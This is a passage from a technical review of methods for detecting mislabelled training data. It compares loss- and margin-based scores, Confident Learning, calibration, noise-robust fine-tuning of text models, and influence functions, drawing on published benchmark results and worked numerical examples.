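The table shows the percentage of errors that seven in-sample scores missed at a noise rate of 20%:

| Score | CIFAR-10, symmetric | CIFAR-10, paired | CIFAR-100, symmetric | CIFAR-100, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, last epoch | 9.0 | 13.3 | 12.6 | 49.3 |
| Margin, last epoch | 9.4 | 11.7 | 15.8 | 29.6 |
| Loss, averaged over epochs | 7.5 | 15.6 | 9.8 | 47.1 |
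| Margin, averaged over epochs | 7.1 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 22.2 |
| Loss from mean probabilities | 7.6 | 8.1 | 9.8 | 41.4 |
| Mean-probability margin | 7.2 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 17.7 |
| Share of epochs in which the top class differs from the label | 7.6 | 5.6 | 12.5 | 17.7 |

Most of these scores perform similarly on symmetric errors, so testing only those errors would give little reason to prefer the margin. On CIFAR-100 with paired errors, the last-epoch loss misses almost half of the errors. Averaging the loss over epochs barely helps, but switching to the margin cuts the miss rate to 29.6%, and also using mean probabilities cuts it to 17.7%. Pickler and colleagues explain that paired noise makes the network uncertain between two particular classes, and the margin measures the gap between them.

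The count of disagreeing epochs does as well as the mean-probability margin on paired errors but worse on symmetric errors in CIFAR-100. The choice of epochs also matters. The researchers used a set of examples with known errors, equal to 5% of the training data, to choose which epochs to average. The averaged loss then missed 7.5% of paired errors on CIFAR-10, down from 15.9%. The mean-probability margin improved only from 6.1% to 5.2%, so its advantage is partly that it needs less tuning.

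### Human and web errors

Real errors were harder to find. The next table adds the miss rates of random flagging and Confident Learning (the prune-by-class variant with out-of-sample probabilities). All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Noise rate | Random flagging | Loss, last epoch | Confident Learning | Mean-probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9.0 | 91.0 | 33.9 | 37.4 | 23.4 |
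| CIFAR-10N, "worst" labels | 40.2 | 59.8 | 15.8 | 16.5 | 12.6 |
| Clothing1M | 38.3 | 61.7 | 32.3 | 38.4 | 28.4 |
| Food-101N | 18.5 | 81.5 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 35.1 |

On CIFAR-10N, every score in the table misses a larger share of the errors when there are fewer of them, probably because majority voting removes one worker's careless mistakes and leaves the pictures that confuse most people, which tend to confuse a network too. On Food-101N, the loss from mean probabilities did slightly better than the margin, missing 33.1% of the errors.

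The Clothing1M comparison used only the part of the training set that has both original and corrected labels. Most detectors did no better than chance on one of the 14 classes, which has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones.

Pickler and colleagues conclude that the mean-probability margin is near the top in all 17 settings. The image results support this better than the tabular ones do. On a dataset of fetal heart recordings with 20% symmetric noise, the margin missed 30.6% of the errors, against 20.9% for a version of CTRL, a method that groups examples by how their scores change during training. On a dataset of human movements, the figures were 8.3% and 3.9%. Yet CTRL did badly on some image datasets, even though the researchers gave it the true noise rate. The benchmark contains no text and no transformers, the networks behind today's language models. It also relies on records from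 many epochs, but a short fine-tuning run provides few.

### Out-of-sample scores and each method's own threshold

Out-of-sample scoring usually made detection worse. On CIFAR-10 with paired errors, the last-epoch margin missed 11.7% of the errors when scored in-sample and 29.1% when scored out-of-sample. Pickler and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they did not test. Each network trains on less data, and networks trained on different parts of the data may differ in confidence, which would make their scores hard to compare.

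Out-of-sample scoring did help where a network had memorised many wrong labels. On the movement dataset, it reduced the miss rate of the last-epoch margin from 31.8% to 25.7%. But averaging the margin over the epochs of a single in-sample run reduced the miss rate to 7.7%, with less compute.

Confident Learning normally determines how many examples to flag, so fixing that number might put it at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore also ran Confident Learning and CTRL without a fixed number, and had the mean-probability margin flag as many examples as each method did. The margin missed fewer errors in 39 of 40 comparisons, although a few of the differences were tiny. On CIFAR-100 with paired errors, prune by class missed 31.0% of the errors and the margin missed 1.7%.

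Prune by class must have reached that 1.7% miss rate by flagging far more than a fifth of the dataset, including many correct labels, because the same margin missed 17.7% when it flagged a fifth. A low miss rate is little evidence of a good detector unless the number of flagged examples is also known.

### Softmax temperature and the order of suspects

The softmax temperature $T$ divides the logits before they become probabilities:

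$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme, and one above 1 makes them more even. Each example's top class stays the same, but the ranking of suspect examples can change. Suppose that, in a three-class problem, example A has a logit of 0 for its label and logits of 2 and −10 for the other classes, while example B has 0 for its label and 1.5 for each of the others.

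| | Example A | Example B | More suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability at $T=1$ | 0.119 | 0.100 | B |
| Label probability at $T=0.5$ | 0.018 | 0.024 | A |
| Logit margin at $T=1$ | 2 | 1.5 | A |
| Logit margin at $T=0.5$ | 4 | 3 | A |

At a temperature of 1, B's two moderate rivals together take more probability from the label than A's single strong one. Lowering the temperature favours the strongest rival, and below about 0.72 A becomes the more suspect. Cross-entropy follows the label probability, so its ranking changes too. The margin ignores every rival except the strongest, and dividing all margins by the same number cannot reorder them. (The temperature can have a similar effect when a formula turns scores into training weights.)

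With two classes, the label competes with only one other class, so its probability is $1/(1+e^{m/T})$, where $m$ is the margin. At any temperature, a larger margin gives a lower probability, so temperature cannot change the ranking by loss at a single epoch.

Averaging probabilities over epochs makes the ranking depend on temperature again, even for the mean-probability margin. Suppose one example in a two-class problem has margins of 4 and −2 in two epochs, and another has a margin of 0.5 in both. At a temperature of 1, their mean-probability margins are 0.20 and 0.50, so the second example is more suspect. At a temperature of 10, they are 0.10 and 0.05, so the first is more suspect. Averaging the logit margins instead gives 1 and 0.5, and their order is the same at every temperature.

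### When calibration helps

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the predictions to which it gives a 70% probability are correct. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) added a calibration step to four detectors. They used the 19 text and tabular datasets, with label errors produced by labelling rules, that George and colleagues had used to compare detectors. For each detector, they deleted the suspect examples, trained a new classifier and measured its loss on clean test data. Calibration significantly reduced this loss for all four detectors.

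The gain seems to come largely from rare classes. The uncalibrated models were underconfident about these classes, so the detectors removed examples from them too readily. After calibration, rare classes lost examples at about the same rate as the whole dataset. In one dataset of text messages, about 10% are spam. Without calibration, the five most suspect messages were all labelled "spam", and three of them really were spam. With calibration, the top five included two spam messages that the rules had labelled as legitimate.

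The improvement depended on clean labels for the calibration set. A few dozen clean labels started to help, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. When the calibration labels were as noisy as the training labels, Chibane and colleagues found that calibrated detectors did better than uncalibrated ones about as often as they did worse. The experiments also used clean validation data to choose what share of examples to delete, between 10% and 90%.

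One test seems to show that calibration makes no difference. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) applied Confident Learning to photographs of faces in which every pixel is labelled "foreground" or "background". They had shrunk the labelled foreground in half of the pictures of women. Varying the temperature from 0.1 to 10 changed the number of suspect pixels by 17, from 18,863,402 to 18,863,419.

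Parikh and colleagues explain this by the thresholds, which are averages of the same probabilities and so move with them. The foreground threshold fell from 0.92 at the lowest temperature to 0.59 at the highest. But this can't be the whole explanation. At a temperature of 0.1, a pixel reaches the threshold if its foreground logit leads by about 0.24, while at 10 it needs a lead of about 3.6, which should exclude some pixels. The count would stay constant if nearly all the disagreements had leads above 3.6, or if the total included disagreements below the threshold. With two classes and both thresholds above 0.5, the method assigns the class with the higher logit, and temperature does not change which class that is.

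The two findings are compatible because the adjustments differ. Using one temperature for all logits scales every margin by the same factor, whereas the calibration that Chibane and colleagues used can also shift one class relative to another. Suppose a message labelled "spam" has a spam logit 1 below its legitimate logit, and a message labelled "legitimate" has a spam logit 0.5 above. The first label has a probability of 0.27 and the second 0.38, and the first is more suspect at any temperature. If the model's spam probabilities are too low and calibration adds 1 to every spam logit, the label probabilities become 0.50 and 0.18, and the second message becomes more suspect.

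The detectors also differ. Chibane and colleagues use the name CleanLab, after the software for Confident Learning, for a detector that ranks examples by their average out-of-sample label probability and has no class thresholds. Calibration can therefore correct a difference between classes that the full method's thresholds already partly correct. With many classes, temperature can reorder suspects, as it did A and B, so a constant number of suspect pixels in a two-class problem doesn't show that temperature is harmless there.

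### Why other benchmarks rank detectors differently

AQuA, the benchmark by Goswami and colleagues, covers more kinds of data than the study by Pickler and colleagues but tests only four detectors. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues, 2023) used the same pretrained image model for every detector, which makes it the closest of these studies to fine-tuning. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025), a benchmark from the database conference VLDB, measured how well classifiers tolerate wrong labels left in the data and did not test detectors.

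| Benchmark | Compared | Data | Errors | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickler and colleagues | 25 detectors | 12 image and tabular datasets | Symmetric, paired, human, web | Share of errors missed |
| Goswami and colleagues | 4 detectors | 17 image, text, tabular and time-series datasets | Four simulated kinds at 2%, 10% and 40% | Weighted F1 of the detector and of the final model |
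| Srikanth and colleagues | 5 detectors | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, chest X-rays, satellite images | Three simulated kinds at 10% to 60%, and real errors | F1 of the detector, AUC of the final model |
| Jackson and colleagues | 22 classifiers | 15 tabular datasets | Random up to 50%, or about 7% concentrated in one subgroup | Accuracy, AUC and fairness |

AQuA ranked SimiFeat first and Confident Learning last. SimiFeat compares an example's label with those of the most similar examples. The ranking is by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AQuA calculates F1 separately for correct and wrong labels, then averages the two, weighted by the size of each group. On this measure, a detector that flags nothing scores 97.0 at a noise rate of 2%, 85.3 at 10% and 45.0 at 40%, an average of 75.8.

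With uniform errors, AUM scored between 75.0 and 76.0 on 15 of the 16 datasets in AQuA's table of results, which suggests that it flagged almost nothing. In the comparison by Pickler and colleagues, the same averaged margin was among the best scores. The threshold probably explains the difference, since Pickler and colleagues specified how many examples to flag. AQuA's results are also weak evidence that asymmetric errors are about as easy to detect as uniform ones, because a detector that flags nothing scores the same on both.

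Confident Learning had the opposite problem. On CIFAR-10 without injected errors, deleting the examples it flagged reduced the final model's F1 score from 74.3 to 46.0. On a dataset of dry beans, the score fell from 91.9 to 57.2. Drops this large on nearly clean data mean it deleted many correct examples. Goswami and colleagues deliberately did little tuning, reasoning that a user who doesn't know where the errors are couldn't tune a detector well.

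Confident Learning did well when it used a better model. Srikanth and colleagues started from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. They either fine-tuned the whole network or left the image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. The table gives F1 scores for finding the wrong labels in CIFAR-100. "Plausible" errors replace a label with the wrong class to which a trained model assigns the highest probability.

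| Errors | Flag every image | Confident Learning, fine-tuned network | Confident Learning, frozen encoder | CLIP without training on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 60% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Paired, 30% | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Plausible, 10% | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Human, 40% | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

At 60% symmetric noise, the fine-tuned version scored slightly below a rule that flags every image. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted the wrong labels, even though each image was scored by a network that had not trained on it. A frozen encoder has less capacity to memorise labels. The frozen version also averaged its predictions over altered copies of each image, but this explains little of the difference. Adding the same averaging to the fine-tuned version raised its score by less than 0.02. On human errors the two versions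 performed equally well, so an advantage on simulated errors again did not carry over to real ones.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested TracIn, which only ranks examples, by the size of their own gradients. The threshold mattered here too, as TracIn's F1 score fell sharply when they flagged too many or too few images. They used Confident Learning's estimate of the number of errors, which happened to be close to the best possible choice, so TracIn's good results depend partly on another detector.

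They then deleted suspect labels from chest X-rays and satellite images and trained new classifiers. They used validation data checked by experts to choose how many labels to delete for each class. On a 5% subset of the X-rays, about 11,000 images, the AUC rose by 3.3 points for an enlarged heart and fell by 0.5 for fluid in the lungs. On a 5% subset of the satellite images, the AUC for landfills rose by 6.1 points. On the full datasets, the effects were small, with some gains and some losses. Larger datasets make a model less sensitive to individual errors, and imperfect detectors also delete useful examples.

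Jackson and colleagues found that good classifiers for tabular data withstand many random label errors. When 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong, the average accuracy of CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, fell from 85.1% to 83.6%. Its AUC fell more, from 84.0 to 78.8, so the tolerance depends partly on the measure. They then flipped 30% of the labels within one subgroup, such as poor patients, mostly in one direction. This changed only about 7% of all labels but reduced the AUC of ResNet, a neural network, by 4.4% on average, about as much as random errors in 30% to 40% of the labels.

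Errors of this kind can also do harm that does not show up in overall performance. On unemployment data, another neural network seemed stable, but the gap in precision between racial groups grew by 700%. Because a miss rate counts every missed error equally, a detector with a low miss rate can leave most of the harm in place if the errors it misses are concentrated in one group.

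## Fine-tuned text classifiers: tolerance of random errors, harm from confusable ones

Pretrained text models withstand many random label errors. BERT, an early example with 110 million parameters, turns a text into numbers, and a small added layer uses them to predict a class. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on four datasets with wrong labels and checked whether methods for handling the errors improved the result.

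Two of the four datasets contain injected errors: AG-News, with 108,000 training articles on four topics, and IMDB, with about 21,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. The other two contain news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá, and their errors come from labelling rules. One rule uses a list of African countries and capitals to find headlines for the class "Africa". Half of the 2,045 Hausa labels are wrong, as are a third of the 1,340 Yorùbá labels. The test labels are correct in all four datasets.

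### Early stopping and four methods for handling errors

Early stopping means keeping the version of the model that did best on a validation set. Zhu and colleagues left the errors in the validation labels too, because a user with noisy data rarely has clean labels to set aside. This works for random errors because the predictions of a model that has learned the real topics match all the correct validation labels, while a model that has memorised its training errors makes mistakes that match neither the correct labels nor the wrong ones. On AG-News, using clean validation labels to choose the model would have changed accuracy by about half a point or less at moderate noise rates and by about two points at the highest rate.

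The four methods were Co-teaching, label smoothing and two kinds of noise matrix. Label smoothing lowers the target for the labelled class slightly below 100% and spreads the remainder over all classes. A noise matrix converts the model's probabilities $p_i$ for the true class into probabilities for the label that the annotator would give:

$$q_j = \sum_i p_i\,T_{ij}$$

The loss then compares $q$ with the given label. Under 45% paired noise, if the model assigns an article to sport with certainty, $q$ is 55% for the label "sport" and 45% for the partner label, so a wrong label does less to change the model's prediction. One version used the true matrix and the other learned it during training. Co-teaching received the true noise rate.

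The table gives test accuracy in percent. All four methods also used early stopping.

| Training | AG-News, 70% symmetric | AG-News, 45% paired | IMDB, 45% | Yorùbá rules | Hausa rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.0 | 74.5 | 83.6 |
| Ordinary, no early stopping | 43.8 | 64.7 | 59.0 | 63.9 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 85.5 | 88.9 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 47.0 |
| Co-teaching | 84.7 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 61.4 | 31.7 |
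| True noise matrix | 83.9 | 92.9 | 78.8 | 66.0 | 46.6 |
| Learned noise matrix | 84.8 | 88.9 | 80.2 | 61.3 | 35.4 |
| Label smoothing | 86.6 | 90.9 | 80.6 | 65.4 | 46.4 |

With injected errors, early stopping alone recovered most of the lost accuracy. No method beat it on every dataset. The largest gain, 4 points, required the true noise matrix, which a user would not have. On Hausa, early stopping did not improve accuracy, and Co-teaching lowered it by 15 points.

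The losses help explain the difference. With 70% symmetric noise on AG-News, the loss at early stopping separated wrong from correct labels with an AUC above 0.90, without any noise-handling method. With the labelling rules, the AUC was clearly lower, and none of the methods raised it. A rule's mistakes depend on the words in the headline, so a model can learn them as easily as it learns the topic. The validation labels contain the same mistakes, so a model that learns them scores higher in validation. In the Hausa data, wrong labels are also so common for the class "Nigeria" that diagonal dominance, which the small-loss rule relies on, does not hold.

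But the Hausa dataset is also about fifty times smaller than AG-News and is in a language BERT handles less well. Zhu and colleagues did not inject random errors into the same headlines, which would have shown how much of the harm came from the pattern of the errors.

### More realistic errors and an uncertain baseline

Agro and Aldarmaki (*Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, 2023) tried other methods on the same headlines. CETA was the most successful. It attaches two different classifiers to one text model and favours examples on which they agree. It reached 49.3% on Hausa and 68.1% on Yorùbá, compared with 47.0% and 64.7% for ordinary BERT.

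Those gains are uncertain. Both baseline figures and their standard deviations are identical to those Zhu and colleagues had published, and the Hausa figure is the one without early stopping. If Agro and Aldarmaki reused them, the gains include any difference between the two set-ups. With correct Yorùbá labels, ordinary BERT scored 76.2% in the newer set-up and 74.5% in the older one, a difference half as large as CETA's gain. Co-teaching varied even more, scoring 48.1% on Hausa in the newer study and 31.7% in the older one, so its failure there reflects the training settings as much as the method.

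Agro and Aldarmaki also tried deleting the examples whose out-of-sample loss was above a threshold. This reduced the noise rate only from 33% to 31% on Yorùbá and from 50% to 47% on Hausa. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points on Yorùbá and barely changed on Hausa. One reason the noise rate fell so little is that they searched only thresholds between 6 and 8. Even a threshold of 6 deletes only examples whose labels the model gives a probability below 0.25%.

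They simulated human errors using labels on which annotators had disagreed. When 30% of the labels were of this kind, accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 82.0% on SNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It fell from 91.0% to 73.0% on TweetNLP, which labels the parts of speech in tweets. None of the methods helped much on either dataset. Some of the SNLI "errors" are debatable, such as whether a woman must be teaching if children in a classroom are watching her at the front. A detector cannot reliably find errors when people would disagree about whether the labels are wrong.

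### Random and confusable errors at the same rate

Isolating the effect of the error pattern requires comparing different kinds of error at the same rate on the same data. Khan and Misri (2026) did this in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* with Laya, a text model with 395 million parameters. Laya reads a message and a multiple-choice question, such as which department should handle a ticket, and gives each option a probability.

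A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the 2,818 training rows and 1,065 test items, each to fit a chosen answer. The same model then answered every question without seeing the intended answer, and only rows where the two answers matched stayed in the data. Khan and Misri corrupted the training labels with symmetric noise and with a form of paired noise they call confusable-pair noise. This second kind replaces a correct label with the wrong option that models trained on clean labels gave the highest average probability. For example, login questions were relabelled as password questions.

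The last column shows a much simpler classifier, which counts words and short sequences of letters, trained on the same labels.

| Wrong labels | Laya's accuracy | Change in points | Confidence minus accuracy | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | – | +6.6 | 85.9% |
| 10% symmetric | 86.7% | −0.2 | −4.6 | 82.8% |
| 20% symmetric | 83.5% | −3.4 | −12.3 | 79.1% |
| 40% symmetric | 78.1% | −8.7 | −24.3 | 66.4% |
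| 20% confusable-pair | 79.4% | −7.4 | −7.2 | 75.8% |

Both 20% runs changed 548 labels, but the confusable errors reduced accuracy more than twice as much. On a question with twelve options, 20% symmetric noise moves less than 2% of a class's labels to each wrong option, while confusable-pair noise moves all 20% to one wrong option. The correct label is still four times as common as the wrong one it is paired with, so an ideal model would lose no accuracy. But Laya had only about 80 training rows per option, and the paired option was already the hardest for it to distinguish from the correct one.

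Khan and Misri ran each noisy setting only once. For 10% symmetric noise, their 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4, so the true loss may not be negligible. They chose the partners from the clean models' mistakes on the test items, which may have fitted the errors too closely to the test and exaggerated their harm. They also did not try a fixed partner chosen at random, so the extra harm could come from concentrating the errors on one option, from choosing a similar option, or from both.

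The trainer uses a tenth of the training rows to adjust Laya's confidence. In the noisy runs, some of these rows were also mislabelled, which may partly explain the shift from overconfidence to underconfidence. The adjustment should not affect accuracy. The data are entirely synthetic, and the test items come from the same generator as the training rows, so wrong labels may do a different amount of harm with real messages and human labels.

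Khan and Misri ran one test of which kind of noise is more realistic, in which a model from another family labelled the test items. It disagreed with the given answer on 3.5% of them. In 18 of its 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, it chose the partner option, compared with about nine expected from random choice among the wrong options. But those 33 items had also been used to determine the partners. Leaving out each item when determining its own partner reduced the count to 16, and leaving out all 33 reduced it to 11. Model-written labels may therefore contain somewhat more confusable errors than symmetric noise does, but 33 cases are too few to say how many more.

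The clean runs also show how much a detector could help. Deleting exactly the 548 wrong rows would leave 2,270, and Laya reached 87.0% with only 2,108 clean rows. Even a detector that also deleted many good rows could help, because 564 clean rows gave an average of 79.8%, slightly more than all 2,818 rows with 20% confusable errors. This assumes, optimistically, that the remaining rows are a fair sample. Confusable errors are also hard to find. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-100 images with 40% paired noise, the loss separated wrong from correct labels with an AUC of only 0.590.

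### One adapter for correct labels and one for errors

Delora, the detector proposed in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, replaces the fixed loss threshold with one that it learns for each example. It relies on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and learns a correction, called an adapter, which is the product of two thin matrices:

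$$W = W_0 + BA$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 32, the value Delora uses, $B$ and $A$ together have about 262,000.

Delora trains two adapters on the same model, one meant to learn from correct labels and one meant to absorb the errors. It accepts an example if the clean adapter gives its label a lower loss than the noisy adapter does:

$$\ell(x_i, y_i;\; W_0 + \Delta_{\text{clean}}) < \ell(x_i, y_i;\; W_0 + \Delta_{\text{noisy}})$$

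A difficult but correct example with a loss of 0.9 under the clean adapter passes if its loss under the noisy adapter is 1.6. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would reject it.

Networks tend to fit correct labels first, and Delora uses this to make its adapters learn different things. It penalises changes to the clean adapter by a factor $t^{h_1}$, which grows with the epoch $t$, and changes to the noisy adapter by $t^{-h_2}$, which shrinks. If both exponents are 1, by the fourth epoch the penalty on the clean adapter has quadrupled and the penalty on the noisy adapter has fallen to a quarter of its initial value. On Trec, a set of questions sorted into six types, with 20% symmetric noise, two adapters outperformed one only when these penalties were used. A single adapter reached 95.2% accuracy, two without the penalties reached 82.3%, and two with them reached 98.5%.

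The adapters also rely on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which labels every training text. The detector trains on examples where GPT-4o agrees with the given label, which serve as correct pairs, and on randomly changed labels, which serve as errors. After selection, GPT-4o relabels the rejected examples, and a new classifier trains on all the examples. The printed formula for the probability that a label is correct has the wrong sign. It makes the probability rise with the clean adapter's loss, which contradicts the selection rule.

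A model that selects its own training examples reinforces the errors in its first selection. Co-teaching uses two networks because of this problem, and *Weed Out, Then Harvest* gives the same reason for Delora's separate detector. Delora's final classifier takes no part in the selection, but the detector's errors can still reach it. The accepted examples also appear in the prompt that GPT-4o uses to relabel the others.

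The table gives test accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B, the language model fine-tuned in the experiments. NoiseAL is an earlier method that also uses a large language model's labels. SST-5 contains film reviews rated on a five-point scale, and AlleNoise contains short texts sorted into 5,692 categories.

| Dataset | Errors | Ordinary fine-tuning | NoiseAL | Delora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trec | 40% paired | 87.4 | 96.0 | 97.4 |
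| SST-5 | 40% paired | 47.7 | 48.1 | 55.4 |
| Hausa | 50%, labelling rules | 49.8 | 52.3 | 60.1 |
| Yorùbá | 33%, labelling rules | 67.0 | 72.1 | 78.6 |
| AlleNoise | 15%, real | 65.8 | 69.8 | 76.3 |

The gains on Hausa and Yorùbá are much larger than any the BERT studies found, but GPT-4o probably accounts for a good part of them. On Trec with 40% paired noise, training only on the accepted examples gave 91.5%, and adding the relabelled ones raised this to 97.4%. On SST-5, GPT-4o answered 70.5% of the test items correctly without fine-tuning. That is well above Delora and even above Llama trained on correct labels (58.1%), so a user with that task could simply use GPT-4o.

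The detection results are harder to interpret. With 40% symmetric noise on Trec, 99.3% of the examples that Delora accepted were correctly labelled, against 60.2% for the small-loss rule. But accepting examples at random would give 60%, so the rule did no better than chance. The same is true on SST-5 and SST-2, another set of film reviews. Zhu and colleagues found that losses separated random errors well in BERT, which suggests that this version of the rule was a weak baseline.

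The 91.5% is also puzzling. With 40% paired noise, Delora reportedly accepted 97% of the correct Trec labels and almost no wrong ones, which leaves about 2,900 nearly clean examples. Yet ordinary training on all the examples with 20% paired noise reached 94.2%. Either the accepted examples were unrepresentative or the detector worked less well than reported. Delora needs clean development data to choose its settings, and the best exponents varied with the noise rate.

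### Missing names and wrong types

A single dataset can contain errors that need different treatment. In named-entity recognition, a model finds names in a text and assigns each a type, such as person or place. Every token has a label, and most are labelled "outside", meaning they are not part of a name. An annotator can miss a name, mark an ordinary word as one, choose the wrong type or mark only part of a name.

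In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had two large language models annotate four datasets with several prompts. The mix of errors varied widely. In BC5CDR, which covers chemicals and diseases, missed names made up 49% to 63% of the errors and wrong types less than 1%. In one set of labels for NoiseBench, a news dataset, half of the errors were wrong types. Smaller models fine-tuned on the labels repeated many of the mistakes. Of the names that one such model missed in the test data, 79% were also missing from the large model's annotations.

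Their method gives suspect tokens zero weight. It considers only tokens where the model being trained disagrees with the label, and it sets a threshold by fitting two curves to the model's confidence in its own predictions. According to the paper's formulas, it drops the tokens below the threshold and keeps those where the model is confident. This is unexpected, because a confident disagreement is usually the stronger sign of a wrong label.

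The "missing" rule applies only to tokens labelled "outside" that the model predicts are names. The "entity" rule applies to tokens labelled as names when the model predicts a different label. The table gives F1 scores for DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, averaged over three sets of labels per dataset. OntoNotes has 18 types of name, and Wikigold comes from Wikipedia.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Missing rule | Entity rule | Both rules | One shared threshold |
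|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 69.6 | 70.7 | 68.8 | 67.2 | 64.4 |
| NoiseBench | 73.7 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| OntoNotes | 58.7 | 59.5 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| Wikigold | 62.2 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 62.4 |

A shared threshold fails because the model's confidence is distributed differently for "outside" tokens and names, and "outside" tokens far outnumber the rest. Using both rules at once fails because together they removed more than twice as many tokens as they did when applied separately, which left too little to learn from.

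Merdjanovska and colleagues report gains of 0.8 to 2.0 points, but they chose the best of six variants for each dataset after seeing the test results. A user who always chose the missing rule would have gained about a point on three datasets and lost 0.2 on NoiseBench. The best variant targeted the most common kind of error in 9 of the 12 sets of labels. Knowing the mix of errors would therefore help, but measuring it requires some clean labels. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the missing rule when the mix is unknown.

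The rules can also do harm when few labels are wrong. On clean labels, the entity rule lowered the score from 89.9 to 87.9 on NoiseBench and from 73.4 to 70.9 on Wikigold. The potential gain from better detection is much larger. On NoiseBench, ignoring all the mislabelled tokens and no others brought the score close to that of training on clean data.

### Wrong labels compared with typing and grammar errors

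Training data can also have errors in the text itself. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the effects of such errors and of wrong labels on three models that generate text. The table shows how accurately the models classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative when 40% of the training examples were corrupted.

| Model | Clean data | Flipped labels | Typing errors | Grammar errors |
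|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 75.5% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 57.7% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 85.1% | 94.1% | 93.8% |

Wrong targets also did the most harm in question answering and translation. But at the same error rate, a flipped label damages an example more than the typing errors did. It makes the whole target wrong, whereas the typing errors changed one character in about a tenth of the words, which leaves a review readable. The comparison shows that mild errors in the text matter little, but it doesn't test severe ones.

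The result for flipped labels also depends heavily on chance. Three more runs of Llama-2 at the same 40% noise rate, with different random seeds, scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The first run lost nothing, and the third did far worse than guessing. This may explain why, in the main experiments, Llama-2 did better on question answering with 40% wrong answers than with 30%. At such noise rates, a difference of a few points between two methods means little unless it holds over several runs.

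GPT-2's score also depended on which labels were flipped. It was 82.3% after random flips and 75.5% (the figure in the table) after flips chosen with influence scores, which estimate how strongly each training example affects a model's predictions.

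## Influence scores on fine-tuned language models

An influence score estimates how the loss on one example would change if training gave another example slightly more weight. Retraining the model without an example measures its influence directly, but doing this for 4,000 examples takes 4,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics that needs only the trained model.

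### Influence on validation loss and self-influence

Let $z$ be a training example and $v$ a validation example. The influence of $z$ on the loss at $v$ is

$$I(z,v) = -\nabla \ell(v)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell(z)$ points in the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest, so extra weight on $z$ moves the parameters the opposite way. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ shrinks the parameter change in directions where the curvature is high. The product with $\nabla\ell(v)$ converts the parameter change into a change in the loss on $v$. A positive score means that extra weight on $z$ raises the loss on $v$, so $z$ is harmful to $v$. Deleting $z$ from $n$ examples amounts to a weight change of $-1/n$.

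Suppose a model has a single parameter, its estimate of some quantity, and its loss is half the squared error. Of 100 training records, 90 give the correct value of 1 and 10 give a wrong value of 5. The average loss is lowest at an estimate of 1.4, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient is 0.4 on a correct record and −3.6 on a wrong one. The influence on the loss of a correct validation record is +1.44 for a wrong training record and −0.16 for a correct one. The formula predicts that deleting one wrong record would lower the validation loss by 0.0144, and retraining without that record lowers it by 0.0139.

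Self-influence uses the same example as both $z$ and $v$, so it needs no validation data. Its magnitude is 12.96 for a wrong record and 0.16 for a correct one. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains that the rest of the data supports a correct example, whereas the model has to adjust specifically to fit a mislabelled one.

Influence on validation loss depends on validation labels that are cleaner than the training labels. If one in ten validation records were also wrong, the average validation gradient would be 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 3.6 = 0, and every training record would have an influence of zero. Self-influence avoids this problem but can miss structured errors, because training on one row lowers the loss on similar rows with the same mistake.

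### The spam test

Koh and Liang introduced the mislabelling test that later studies of influence scores adopted. They flipped a random 10% of the labels in a training set of 4,147 emails and trained a simple linear classifier (logistic regression) on word counts. They simulated a person who checks the emails in order of self-influence and corrects any flipped label. Over 40 repeats with different flips, the simulated person needed fewer checks to repair the data this way than by starting from the highest training loss or checking at random.

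For this classifier, the size of an email's self-influence is

$$(1-p)^2 \; x^\top H^{-1} x$$

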